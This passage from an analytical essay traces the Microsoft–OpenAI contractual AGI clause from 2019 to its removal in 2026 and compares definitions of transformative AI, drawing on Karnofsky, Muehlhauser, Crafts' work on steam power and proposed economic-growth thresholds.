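| "Systems" | Either reading applies, since it is one general model | This part alone does not rule it out |
| "Outperform" | Being faster or cheaper than a typical worker is enough | It must beat good professionals on quality across most fields |
| "Most" | Just over half is enough | The word means nearly all |
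| "Economically valuable work" | Only work on a computer counts | Physical work and care in person also count, and make up at least half of the total |

Brockman could well be right if all the easier readings apply together. The published scores make this plausible but do not prove it. He is wrong if "highly autonomous" means that nobody has to check the work, even for computer work alone, because a system with Astra's score on AutomationBench would leave too many workflows unfinished or wrong.

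His case also fails under the literal reading, which counts all paid work, unless computer work makes up well over half of the total. Weighting work by wages would help his case if desk jobs pay better on average than manual ones. Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in his own definition.

The choice of reading would also determine whether the promise to rivals could still apply. If OpenAI officially adopted Brockman's view, it could not, because no other project could come close to building AGI before OpenAI did. On a stricter reading, another project still could. If OpenAI still considers itself bound by what it wrote in 2018, it would then have to judge whether any safety-conscious rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

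## The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement: a profit threshold, then an expert panel, then no clause

Unlike OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival, its agreement with Microsoft had a counterparty that could take it to court. For almost seven years, that agreement also depended on the arrival of AGI. The two companies added a profit test, later brought in an expert panel, and dropped the AGI condition entirely in April 2026.

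### 2019: a licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to build a product because it thought this would change its focus. On 22 July it announced that it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

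Microsoft had bought access only to "pre-AGI" technology. If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, the board could cut off Microsoft's access to it. OpenAI would then have sole control of its most valuable systems, and Microsoft would have only older ones. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was originally meant to stop potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

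The contract stayed confidential until May 2026, when it became a public exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page document defines AGI in the charter's words, except that "systems" becomes "a system". Read literally, the singular rules out a collection of narrow machines, though a lawyer might not put much weight on this because many contracts provide that the singular includes the plural. The charter's other ambiguities remained.

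Accounts differ on how seriously Microsoft took the clause. In *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, Jin (2025) writes that some Microsoft executives objected to it as arbitrary and unenforceable, but that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind on AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that executives had few reservations because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. Both accounts could be true of different people at Microsoft.

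### 2023: the $100 billion threshold

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the new terms tied AGI to profit. The public learned of this only in December 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion.

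The $100 billion figure came from the combined limit on what OpenAI's early investors could receive. In 2019 OpenAI's non-profit set up a "capped-profit" company beneath it, which could raise money from investors but limited their returns. For example, an investor who put in $1 billion under a cap of ten times could receive at most $10 billion, however much the company earned.

Most of it belonged to Microsoft. The Decoder, citing The Information, says that Microsoft's maximum return was $92 billion in 2023 and has risen since. Court documents support the number. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for that return on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money.

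Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had never thought the cap was very restrictive. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court filings, she wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies". So nobody seems to have reached $100 billion by estimating how much a generally intelligent machine would earn, and a different investment round would have produced a different threshold for AGI.

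Press accounts disagree about whether the profit test replaced the charter's definition of AGI or added to it. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (2024) reports that the two companies agreed AGI would arrive once OpenAI had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The Decoder, working from the same report by The Information, describes the profit test as an addition, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

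Later reporting suggests a third arrangement, with two separate contract terms. Jin and The Information both reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's board could declare "AGI" and, separately, "sufficient AGI". To declare AGI, the board needed only to act in good faith, and the declaration would let OpenAI limit Microsoft's access to future technology. To declare sufficient AGI, the board had to determine, by a method Microsoft approved, that OpenAI's systems could generate the investors' maximum profits. OpenAI could then sell or license all its technology through other cloud providers, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights.

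If this account is right, the profit test was separate from the charter's wording and didn't change it. That seems the most likely reading, since two news organisations reported the separate term and it explains why the earlier summaries conflict. But the account rests largely on unnamed sources, and the 2019 contract can't settle the question because it predates the profit test.

### 2025: a dispute, then an expert panel

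By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its capped-profit company into an ordinary for-profit one, which required Microsoft's consent. Altman was publicly suggesting that AGI was close. Jin reports that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

Such a declaration would have been hard to reconcile with the 2019 wording, because programming makes up far less than half of economically valuable work. However, a court applying a good-faith standard would have examined the board's honesty rather than the agent's abilities. Microsoft could have sued, but that would have meant a long legal fight with its most important supplier.

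Microsoft had a lot to lose, since the contract reportedly also barred it from developing AGI on its own until 2030. It asked OpenAI to remove the clause or guarantee access to its technology after AGI. The Decoder mentions replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence" as a possible compromise, which would push the threshold further into the future.

The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the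 panel verified AGI. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, counted the panel as a win for Microsoft, because previously OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The extension to 2032 probably mattered more, because Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models even if the panel had accepted a claim of AGI far too easily.

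OpenAI's announcement does not mention sufficient AGI or any profit figure. The restructuring also gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company as ordinary equity, which has no maximum return, so the $100 billion figure no longer matched any amount owed to investors.

### 2026: no change, then no clause

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI and distribute some of its products, which raised the question of whether OpenAI's terms with Microsoft still held. The *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), issued on 27 February, said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but did not give the definition.

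Two months later the companies removed AGI from their commercial terms. OpenAI (2026) announced the change on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

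The immediate cause was cloud computing rather than a new view of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft thought this might breach their existing contract.

| Terms | Who decides | What AGI would change for OpenAI | What AGI would change for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
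| 2019 | OpenAI's board | It could withhold its technology from then on | It would lose access to that technology |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" (reported) | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | It could sell all its technology through other clouds | It would lose its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, and a panel verifies | It could stop sharing revenue and sell access to its models through other clouds | It would lose the revenue share, exclusivity and research rights, but keep models and products to 2032 |
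| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

Reports also disagree about the terms in force before October 2025. The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft would lose access if the board declared AGI, as in the first row. But according to The Decoder, a source told The Information in December 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

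### Measuring the ability to earn $100 billion

An accountant applying the profit test would have to settle several questions that the published accounts mostly leave open, even though the test contains a number and so sounds more exact than the charter.

According to The Decoder, the systems did not need to earn the profits, only to be capable of earning them. The test therefore defines AGI by capability, even though it uses money, and applying it means forecasting prices, sales and costs for years ahead. A small change in the assumed growth of sales could determine whether the same model passes or fails, which explains why Microsoft wanted to approve the method.

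The accounts describe the $100 billion as a total but give no period for it. With no time limit, a product that earns $1 billion a year would qualify if someone expected it to last a century. An accountant would normally discount later profits, because money in the future is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 10%, $1 billion a year for ever is worth only $10 billion today, so the product would have to earn ten times as much, $10 billion a year, to reach the threshold.

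The choice of which costs to count matters even more. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the main totals, and *OpenAI财务数据* ("OpenAI's financial data"; Yang, 2026) breaks them down. Revenue was $13.07 billion. Costs were about $34 billion, including $19.18 billion for research and development and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing. The last two rows below follow from these figures by subtraction.

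| Costs deducted from 2025 revenue | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything, including charges linked to the change of corporate form | –$38.5 billion |
| All operating costs | –$20.9 billion |
| Operating costs except research and development | –$1.7 billion |
| Operating costs except research, development, sales and marketing | +$4.0 billion |

The cost of training a model falls under research and development. OpenAI could argue for leaving it out of the profit calculation, since a finished model costs nothing more to train and the question is what that model can earn. Microsoft could reply that a company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the profit figure for 2025 by about $19 billion.

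Net profit can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was only $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares, which became more costly as Anthropic's valuation rose. Under a test based on net profit, that rise in valuation would have moved Anthropic further from AGI.

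The test also requires someone to decide how much of a company's profit to credit to a system. ChatGPT's income depends on its brand, its sales staff and several models. One way to isolate a new model's contribution is to compare the company's profit with and without it. If OpenAI would earn $30 billion a year with the new model and $22 billion with the old one, the new model contributes $8 billion a year. At that rate, it would take 12.5 years to reach the threshold, compared with a little over three years if it were credited with the whole $30 billion.

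Finally, some of what OpenAI's systems earn shows up in Microsoft's accounts. Yang reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, mostly for research and for running its products. These payments reduce OpenAI's profit but are income for Microsoft. Hood expected this in 2019, when she wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from its cloud business.

### A narrow success and a general failure

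Even with all these questions settled, profit and generality can come apart in both directions.

An AI system that can only write and correct software could pass the $100 billion profit test, even though it cannot book a meeting or read an X-ray. If ten million programmers each paid $3,000 a year for it, it would bring in $30 billion a year. With annual running costs of $10 billion, it would make a profit of $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in total after five years. Many companies have also earned $100 billion in total without any AI, by selling oil or telephones.

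Now suppose a system can do any office worker's whole job for $2,000 a year in computing costs. Three companies have equally good systems, and competition has brought the price down to $2,020. One company sells enough to do the work of 100 million people. At a profit of $20 per worker, it makes $2 billion a year and needs 50 years to earn $100 billion. If each of those workers would have cost $50,000 a year, employers save about $4.8 trillion annually. The system has transformed office work, and nearly all the benefit has gone to the employers who buy it.

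Without the two competitors, the same company might charge $20,000, make $1.8 trillion a year at the same volume, and pass the threshold in under three weeks. So whether the system is "capable" of earning $100 billion depends on the competition as well as the system's abilities, and a rival's product launch could mean it no longer counts as AGI. The charter's wording avoids this problem, because a competitor's prices don't affect how well a system does the work.

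### How far OpenAI was from the threshold

If the test had required realised profit, OpenAI would not have been close to meeting it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press reports on a presentation to investors on 10 November. Revenue rose by around 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion, while the operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The loss figures are less reliable than the audited figures for 2025 because they come from The Information, which cites an unnamed source.

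If past losses counted against the total, OpenAI would have moved further from the threshold as it grew. Its operating losses were about $8.8 billion in 2024, $20.9 billion in 2025 and a reported $21 billion in the middle two quarters of 2026, a total of over $50 billion. OpenAI would need to earn this back and then another $100 billion.

Its forecasts don't suggest it expects to do so soon. In December 2024 The Decoder wrote that OpenAI expected its first annual profit in 2029. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites more recent reporting that the company projects nearly $280 billion of negative free cash flow between 2026 and 2030. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, counts spending on data centres immediately, whereas profit spreads it over several years. Even so, a realised total of $100 billion before the 2030s looks very unlikely on these numbers.

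OpenAI had a much better case on the "ability" reading. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, a price that makes sense only if they expected it eventually to earn far more than $100 billion. Microsoft could object that investors were pricing the systems OpenAI would build later rather than those it already had, which seems right. But the accountants would then have to value the existing systems separately, and no market sets a price for a company's present models alone.

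### What the panel would have had to decide

The October 2025 agreement gave the decision to a panel of experts, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who would serve on it, how many members it would have, who would appoint them or what evidence they would see. It also gives no criteria for AGI and no standard of proof.

The standard of proof alone could have decided the outcome. Suppose five experts examine a system and each thinks there is a 60% chance that it meets the definition of AGI. All five would vote yes if the standard were "more likely than not", but no if it were "beyond reasonable doubt".

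The experts would also have needed to interpret the definition. If the contract still used its 2019 wording, they would have had to resolve the charter's ambiguities about autonomy, "most" and physical work without published guidance. Two equally good panels could easily have disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition.

Only OpenAI could start the process, and it had a strong reason to start early. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the revenue share at about 20%, which would be $2 billion of OpenAI's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026. If the clause had survived until September, Brockman's opinion that OpenAI had reached AGI could have opened a dispute worth billions of dollars a year.

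### Why the two devices made sense in a contract

The profit test and the panel are both poor definitions of general intelligence, but the companies were writing a contract. A contract needs a trigger that neither side can activate alone and that a court can apply. The 2019 clause failed the first requirement because OpenAI's board could activate the trigger by itself.

Other industries have learned from disputes to tie payments to events that are easy to verify. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. After one storm in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bonds covered. Such bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Payments in biotech acquisitions often depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration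 has approved a drug by a certain date.

The profit test was meant to tie AGI to something measurable. Judges cannot say what intelligence is, but they regularly hear accountants argue about the profits a business could have made. The threshold also made it fairer to ask Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights, because by then OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft its capped return. The term "sufficient AGI" makes sense if it means AGI sufficient to pay the investors. The weakness was that Microsoft had to approve the method for applying the test. This stopped OpenAI from acting alone, but it also let Microsoft delay a declaration of AGI by rejecting one method after another.

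A panel removes that veto, and it resembles the drug regulator more than the wind gauge. Commercial contracts often leave a technical question to an outside expert, and a judge then has to decide only whether the expert did what the contract required. This can work even when the question is partly a matter of judgment, if both sides trust the procedure. But the drug regulator works from published rules and a long record of past decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI's panel might have worked well if they had agreed on detailed rules in private, but outsiders had no way to check.

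The April 2026 terms meet both requirements better than the profit threshold or the expert panel, because they depend on two dates and a sum of money. A court can check whether a date has passed, and neither company can make 2030 arrive sooner. According to Reuters, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer makes new deals that end when it reaches AGI. But Reuters also cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, at least one contract still needs a way to determine whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

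## Transformative AI: change on the scale of the industrial revolution

Microsoft and OpenAI wanted a definition of AGI that would settle their rights, whereas Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a definition of advanced AI that would help it decide where to give money. It favoured causes that could affect many people deeply, and it accepted a high chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) suggested asking whether a development could compare with the most significant ones in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought most causes could not, but AI might be an exception.

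### Two definitions that can come apart

Under Karnofsky's first definition, AI is transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" either of those two revolutions. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists have to do, without human help, to develop some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
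- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The online forum LessWrong contrasts the term with AGI and superintelligence, which refer to what a system can do, whereas "transformative" refers to its effects on humanity. That is true of the first definition but only partly of the second. Its description about jobs and wages concerns capability alone, so a laboratory could in principle meet it before selling anything. Its description about scientists combines a capability of the AI with an effect of the technology it could develop, so nobody could confirm it until that technology had changed the world. Its description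 about surveillance and weapons requires an effect.

Karnofsky counted only jobs that existed in 2016, which avoids a problem with Nilsson's test, where the score can drop when automated jobs disappear from the list. Karnofsky also joined jobs and wages with "and/or", which makes his description easier to meet. A machine that does most jobs still qualifies even if those jobs account for only a third of total wages.

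Karnofsky wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose a system could do most of the jobs of 2016 at a clerk's wage, but governments ban it before any employer can use it. It meets the second definition but not the first. Or suppose AI helps human physicists work three times as fast, and they develop an energy source so cheap that it transforms the world economy. This meets the first definition because AI precipitated the transition, but it fits none of the three descriptions in the second. The AI could not have done the physicists' work unaided, it cannot do most jobs, and the energy source is not a technology centred on AI.

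He expected such cases to be unusual. He thought an AI able to do most jobs would probably far surpass people in a few fields, and so would likely fit one of the other descriptions too. Using the second definition, he forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036).

### Why AI could qualify without most human abilities

The existing terms all required AI to have broad abilities. Karnofsky cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Wikipedia at the time described AGI as able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. High-level machine intelligence meant AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

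A grantmaker watching only for these could overlook a narrower system with an equally large effect. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that analyses scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did, even though it might be unable to cook a meal or comfort a patient. He also mentioned AI that greatly reduces the labour of interpreting surveillance data, though he thought whether it would be transformative depended on how events played out.

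He included systems like these for two reasons. Their risks and benefits might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. His forecast also depended on many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which did not require replicating most functions of the human brain. For example, if three independent paths each had a 4% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 11.5%, enough to support his estimate.

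Karnofsky thought that anything meeting one of the older definitions would probably meet his description about jobs and wages. An expensive system could be an exception. If it could do any human's work but cost $10,000 an hour, it would be AGI on the Wikipedia definition but wouldn't meet his requirement of costing about as much as employing people.

### How large a change he meant

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition understandably misunderstood it, taking the term to mean much less than Open Philanthropy intended. He suspected that they were thinking of the "4th industrial revolution", a popular phrase that usually refers to a far smaller change.

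To show how large a change he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment over about three thousand years: life expectancy at birth, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. He used war-making capacity as a proxy for technological power because historians have unusually good records of it.

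The data come from Muehlhauser's report *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World output per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year (in 1990 prices) until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. The Black Death and the two world wars are barely visible on charts of this scale.

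Much of the early data is rough. Muehlhauser based the pre-industrial line for life expectancy on historians' general view, and the figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no usable long-run measure of happiness or social ties. Still, the rise after 1800 is so large that better data would probably still show it.

It is harder to say what change would be "comparable" today. Another 36-year gain would take average life expectancy past 100. Output per person grew about 33-fold from its pre-industrial peak, and another 33-fold rise would bring it to roughly $214,000 in the same prices. But the share of people who have escaped extreme poverty cannot exceed 100%, so once most people have escaped it, no technology can repeat the gain. Anyone testing for transformative AI would therefore have to choose which measures count and how much each must change.

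In a footnote, Muehlhauser changed the forecast to a decent chance that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in" such an impact within the next few decades, though the full impact might take longer. He compared this with the industrial revolution, whose eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later.

This definition of transformative AI does not specify a capability or require that the change has already happened. Three judges checking the same forecast in 2036 could therefore reach different answers if one looked for systems able to do most of the jobs of 2016, another for a transformed world, and the third for signs that a transformation had become inevitable.

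### Three levels of transformation

Some of the confusion arose because people used "transformative" for changes of different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, compared four definitions. Besides Karnofsky's, they quoted one by Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, who described AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". They considered this circular, since "radical" needs defining as much as "transformative" does. In a later definition, Dafoe and Baobao Zhang described AI whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. The fourth definition, from Gruetzemacher's earlier work, was AI replacing people in a large portion of economically useful work, such as half.

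The comparisons with the industrial revolution avoid the circularity, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found it far from obvious which changes would count as comparable. The definitions also differ on whether the change must happen. Dafoe's covers AI that "could" lead to such a change, while Karnofsky's first definition applies only if AI brings one about.

Their own proposal starts from irreversibility. A change is transformative if it is practically irreversible, and it can then be more or less *broad*, depending on how many parts of life it affects, and more or less *extreme*, depending on its size for the time it takes. They first distinguished two levels and, in a later version, three:

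| Level | Criteria | Historical comparison | AI that might lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | Wider use of existing surveillance systems, or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people control in ordinary language, or automated decision-making across many industries |
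| Radically transformative | As above, and also radical change in measures of human progress, or the reversal of trends that people thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | One system, or many together, able to do most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, so someone who calls AI transformative because it is comparable to electricity means a smaller change than Karnofsky does. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. Garfinkel (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. He thinks AI is already emerging as a general-purpose technology and could become a "revolutionary technology" if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*,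 also considers AI a likely general-purpose technology, but doubts that machines will soon improve themselves and take over the economy, partly because so much work is physical, like cutting hair or calming a crying toddler.

The levels make claims about AI clearer, but their criteria are loose. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in, since people have typed on it for well over a century and are very unlikely to switch. That change is practically irreversible but fairly trivial, so someone also has to judge whether the affected part of life is important. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by AI's *potential* to cause the change, because nobody can be sure of the result in advance. A surveillance system could therefore count as narrowly transformative while it sits unused, and its failure to change anything would not prove that it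 lacked the potential.

They leave open whether AI must pass through the lower levels first. Steam power was a general-purpose technology before it contributed to a wider transformation, which suggests people may get some warning. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading directly to broader change. A radical innovation might also skip the lower levels altogether.

### Who would declare it, and when

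None of these authors specifies who decides whether AI has met their definition. Karnofsky meant his second definition to help people judge for themselves, and his requirement that people "widely" credit a technology effectively leaves the decision to future historians.

A more formal test could have a panel of economic historians choose measures in advance, then meet every ten years to vote on whether those measures had changed enough and whether AI was responsible. A majority vote would be more practical than unanimity, because historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Others have proposed replacing the historical comparison with a rate of economic growth, which would simplify the vote.

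The panel might have to wait a long time. Suppose it had judged the industrial revolution by whether world output per person had reached about $400, double its highest pre-industrial level. If growth was steady between the estimates for 1850 and 1900, the world passed that mark around 1868, almost a century after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The choice of measure would also have mattered. Kishtainy notes that output per worker in Britain rose early in the industrial revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages caught up with productivity growth only after 1850.

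Later technologies raised productivity sooner. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years. For electricity in America, the delay was about 40 years from the first commercial generating stations, and for computers it was shorter. If AI took half as long as electricity, the panel would have to wait about 20 years from whichever product it chose as the starting point.

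### Separating AI from other causes

The panel would also need to know how much of the change AI caused. Crafts estimated steam's contribution using growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. An economist multiplies the growth of each kind of capital per worker by that capital's share of national income, then adds the technology's own efficiency gains, weighted by its importance in the economy.

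Steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but steam engines earned only about 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts assumed no gain in efficiency for those decades, so that was steam's whole contribution. With railways included, steam's contribution rose to 0.20 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870.

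The same method would work for AI. If chips, data centres and AI software earned 3% of national income, and their quantity per worker grew by 30% a year, they would add 0.9 percentage points a year before any gain in efficiency.

However, Crafts points out that growth accounting does not show how much faster the economy grew than it would have without a technology. Without steam engines, investors would have put their money into something else, perhaps better waterwheels, and nobody knows how much growth that would have produced. His figures also exclude spillovers, the benefits to other businesses that the technology's makers are not paid for. If AI helped chemists find a cheap new battery, much of the gain might appear in the accounts as progress in batteries.

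AI's boundaries are also unclear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that radical transformations seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social changes, and that AI is more like a method that produces such a cluster. The panel would have to decide whether a warehouse robot counts as AI, robotics, or both.

Karnofsky's first definition requires AI to "precipitate" a transition, so AI could meet it by starting one that other technologies then carried forward. "The most significant driver", which he uses in two of the three descriptions, requires comparing AI with every other cause. Crafts concludes that steam was never important enough to dominate British growth, although it could still have been the largest single influence. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the changes in his charts, but thinks this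 could well be wrong.

### Steam power in 1810

Muehlhauser thinks the transformation may already have been guaranteed by 1810. British engineers had been using Watt's engine for decades by then. Crafts reports that Britain had 35,000 horsepower from steam and 120,000 from water in 1800, and 160,000 from each in 1830. If both grew at constant rates, steam supplied about 58,000 horsepower in 1810 and water about 132,000. A panel meeting that year would have had to judge steam mostly by its use in a few industries, such as mining and cotton.

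| Criterion | Likely verdict in 1810 | Verdict with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's first definition: precipitates a transition | No | Probably, though historians dispute steam's importance |
| Could do the tasks behind most jobs or wages | No | No |
| Main driver of a transition | No | Disputed |
| Narrowly transformative | Arguably, in mining | Yes |
| Transformative, like electricity | No | Yes |
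| Future transformation already locked in | Nobody could tell | Perhaps |

The answer on jobs is still "no" in hindsight. Steam engines could not do most people's work, and even in 1870 farming and most services hardly used them. If steam did precipitate the industrial revolution, it did so with far less capability than Karnofsky's description of jobs requires, which supports his decision to accept other ways for AI to qualify as transformative.

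The best economists of the time, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley, writing for VoxEU, an economics website. They had good reason to. Food, wool, timber and charcoal all came from the land, and producing more meant farming worse land or working the same land harder, so profits and wages would eventually fall. In 1817 Ricardo still wrote that the laws of nature would make low profits and wages permanent. Wrigley writes that people did not fully appreciate the change the industrial revolution brought until Karl Marx's generation.

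An expert with modern energy statistics might have disagreed with Ricardo. Coal already supplied about 79% of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the century. Using it freed the economy from depending on each year's plant growth, and the steam engine could turn its heat into motion. Wrigley considers steam essential to sustained growth. This is compatible with steam adding only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth at the time, because a technology can contribute little in its early decades and still remove the obstacle that would have stopped growth later.

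The price of steam power would not have helped the panel, because a steam horsepower in Lancashire textile mills cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The high-pressure engines that later made steam much cheaper were already in use in Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, but textile mills could not use them economically until the 1840s. A Manchester mill owner had little reason to expect cheaper steam power, though a visit to Cornwall might have suggested it.

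The dating of the industrial revolution is still imprecise. *What Was the Industrial Revolution?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, says only that sustained growth in British and American incomes began "at some point in the first half of the 19th century".

The small effect of AI on productivity so far is therefore only weak evidence against its being transformative, since steam would have looked no better at a similar stage. It is not evidence in favour either, because a technology that never amounts to much also has a small effect at first. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. This suggests looking instead at whether AI has changed how scientists and engineers make discoveries. A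 panel could check that long before it could measure the results in national income, though it would still have to guess whether those discoveries would add up to another industrial revolution.

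## Economic growth as the threshold

A growth-rate threshold would leave historians much less to argue about, because governments estimate output every year. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, needed a number to forecast transformative AI. In an interview about her forecast (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*), she started with the comparison to the industrial revolution, then defined transformative AI as AI that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

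Her colleague Tom Davidson used a similar figure to define "explosive" growth, rather than a kind of AI. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at GWP growth of more than 30% a year, and gives Cotra's as roughly 20–30%. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, which would rule out transformative AI in Cotra's sense before then.

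Microsoft's Satya Nadella proposed a lower figure in 2025, while his company's rights still depended on the AGI clause. He told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that companies' own claims to have reached AGI were "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Shortly before, he had mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world, so he probably meant 10% as a rough guide. He also mistakenly suggested that the developed world's growth of about 2% disappears after adjusting for inflation, but the usual 2% figure already excludes inflation.

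### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large after *T* years. Setting this equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | Roughly the world's growth since 1900 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 1.6 times | Nadella, for the developed world after inflation |
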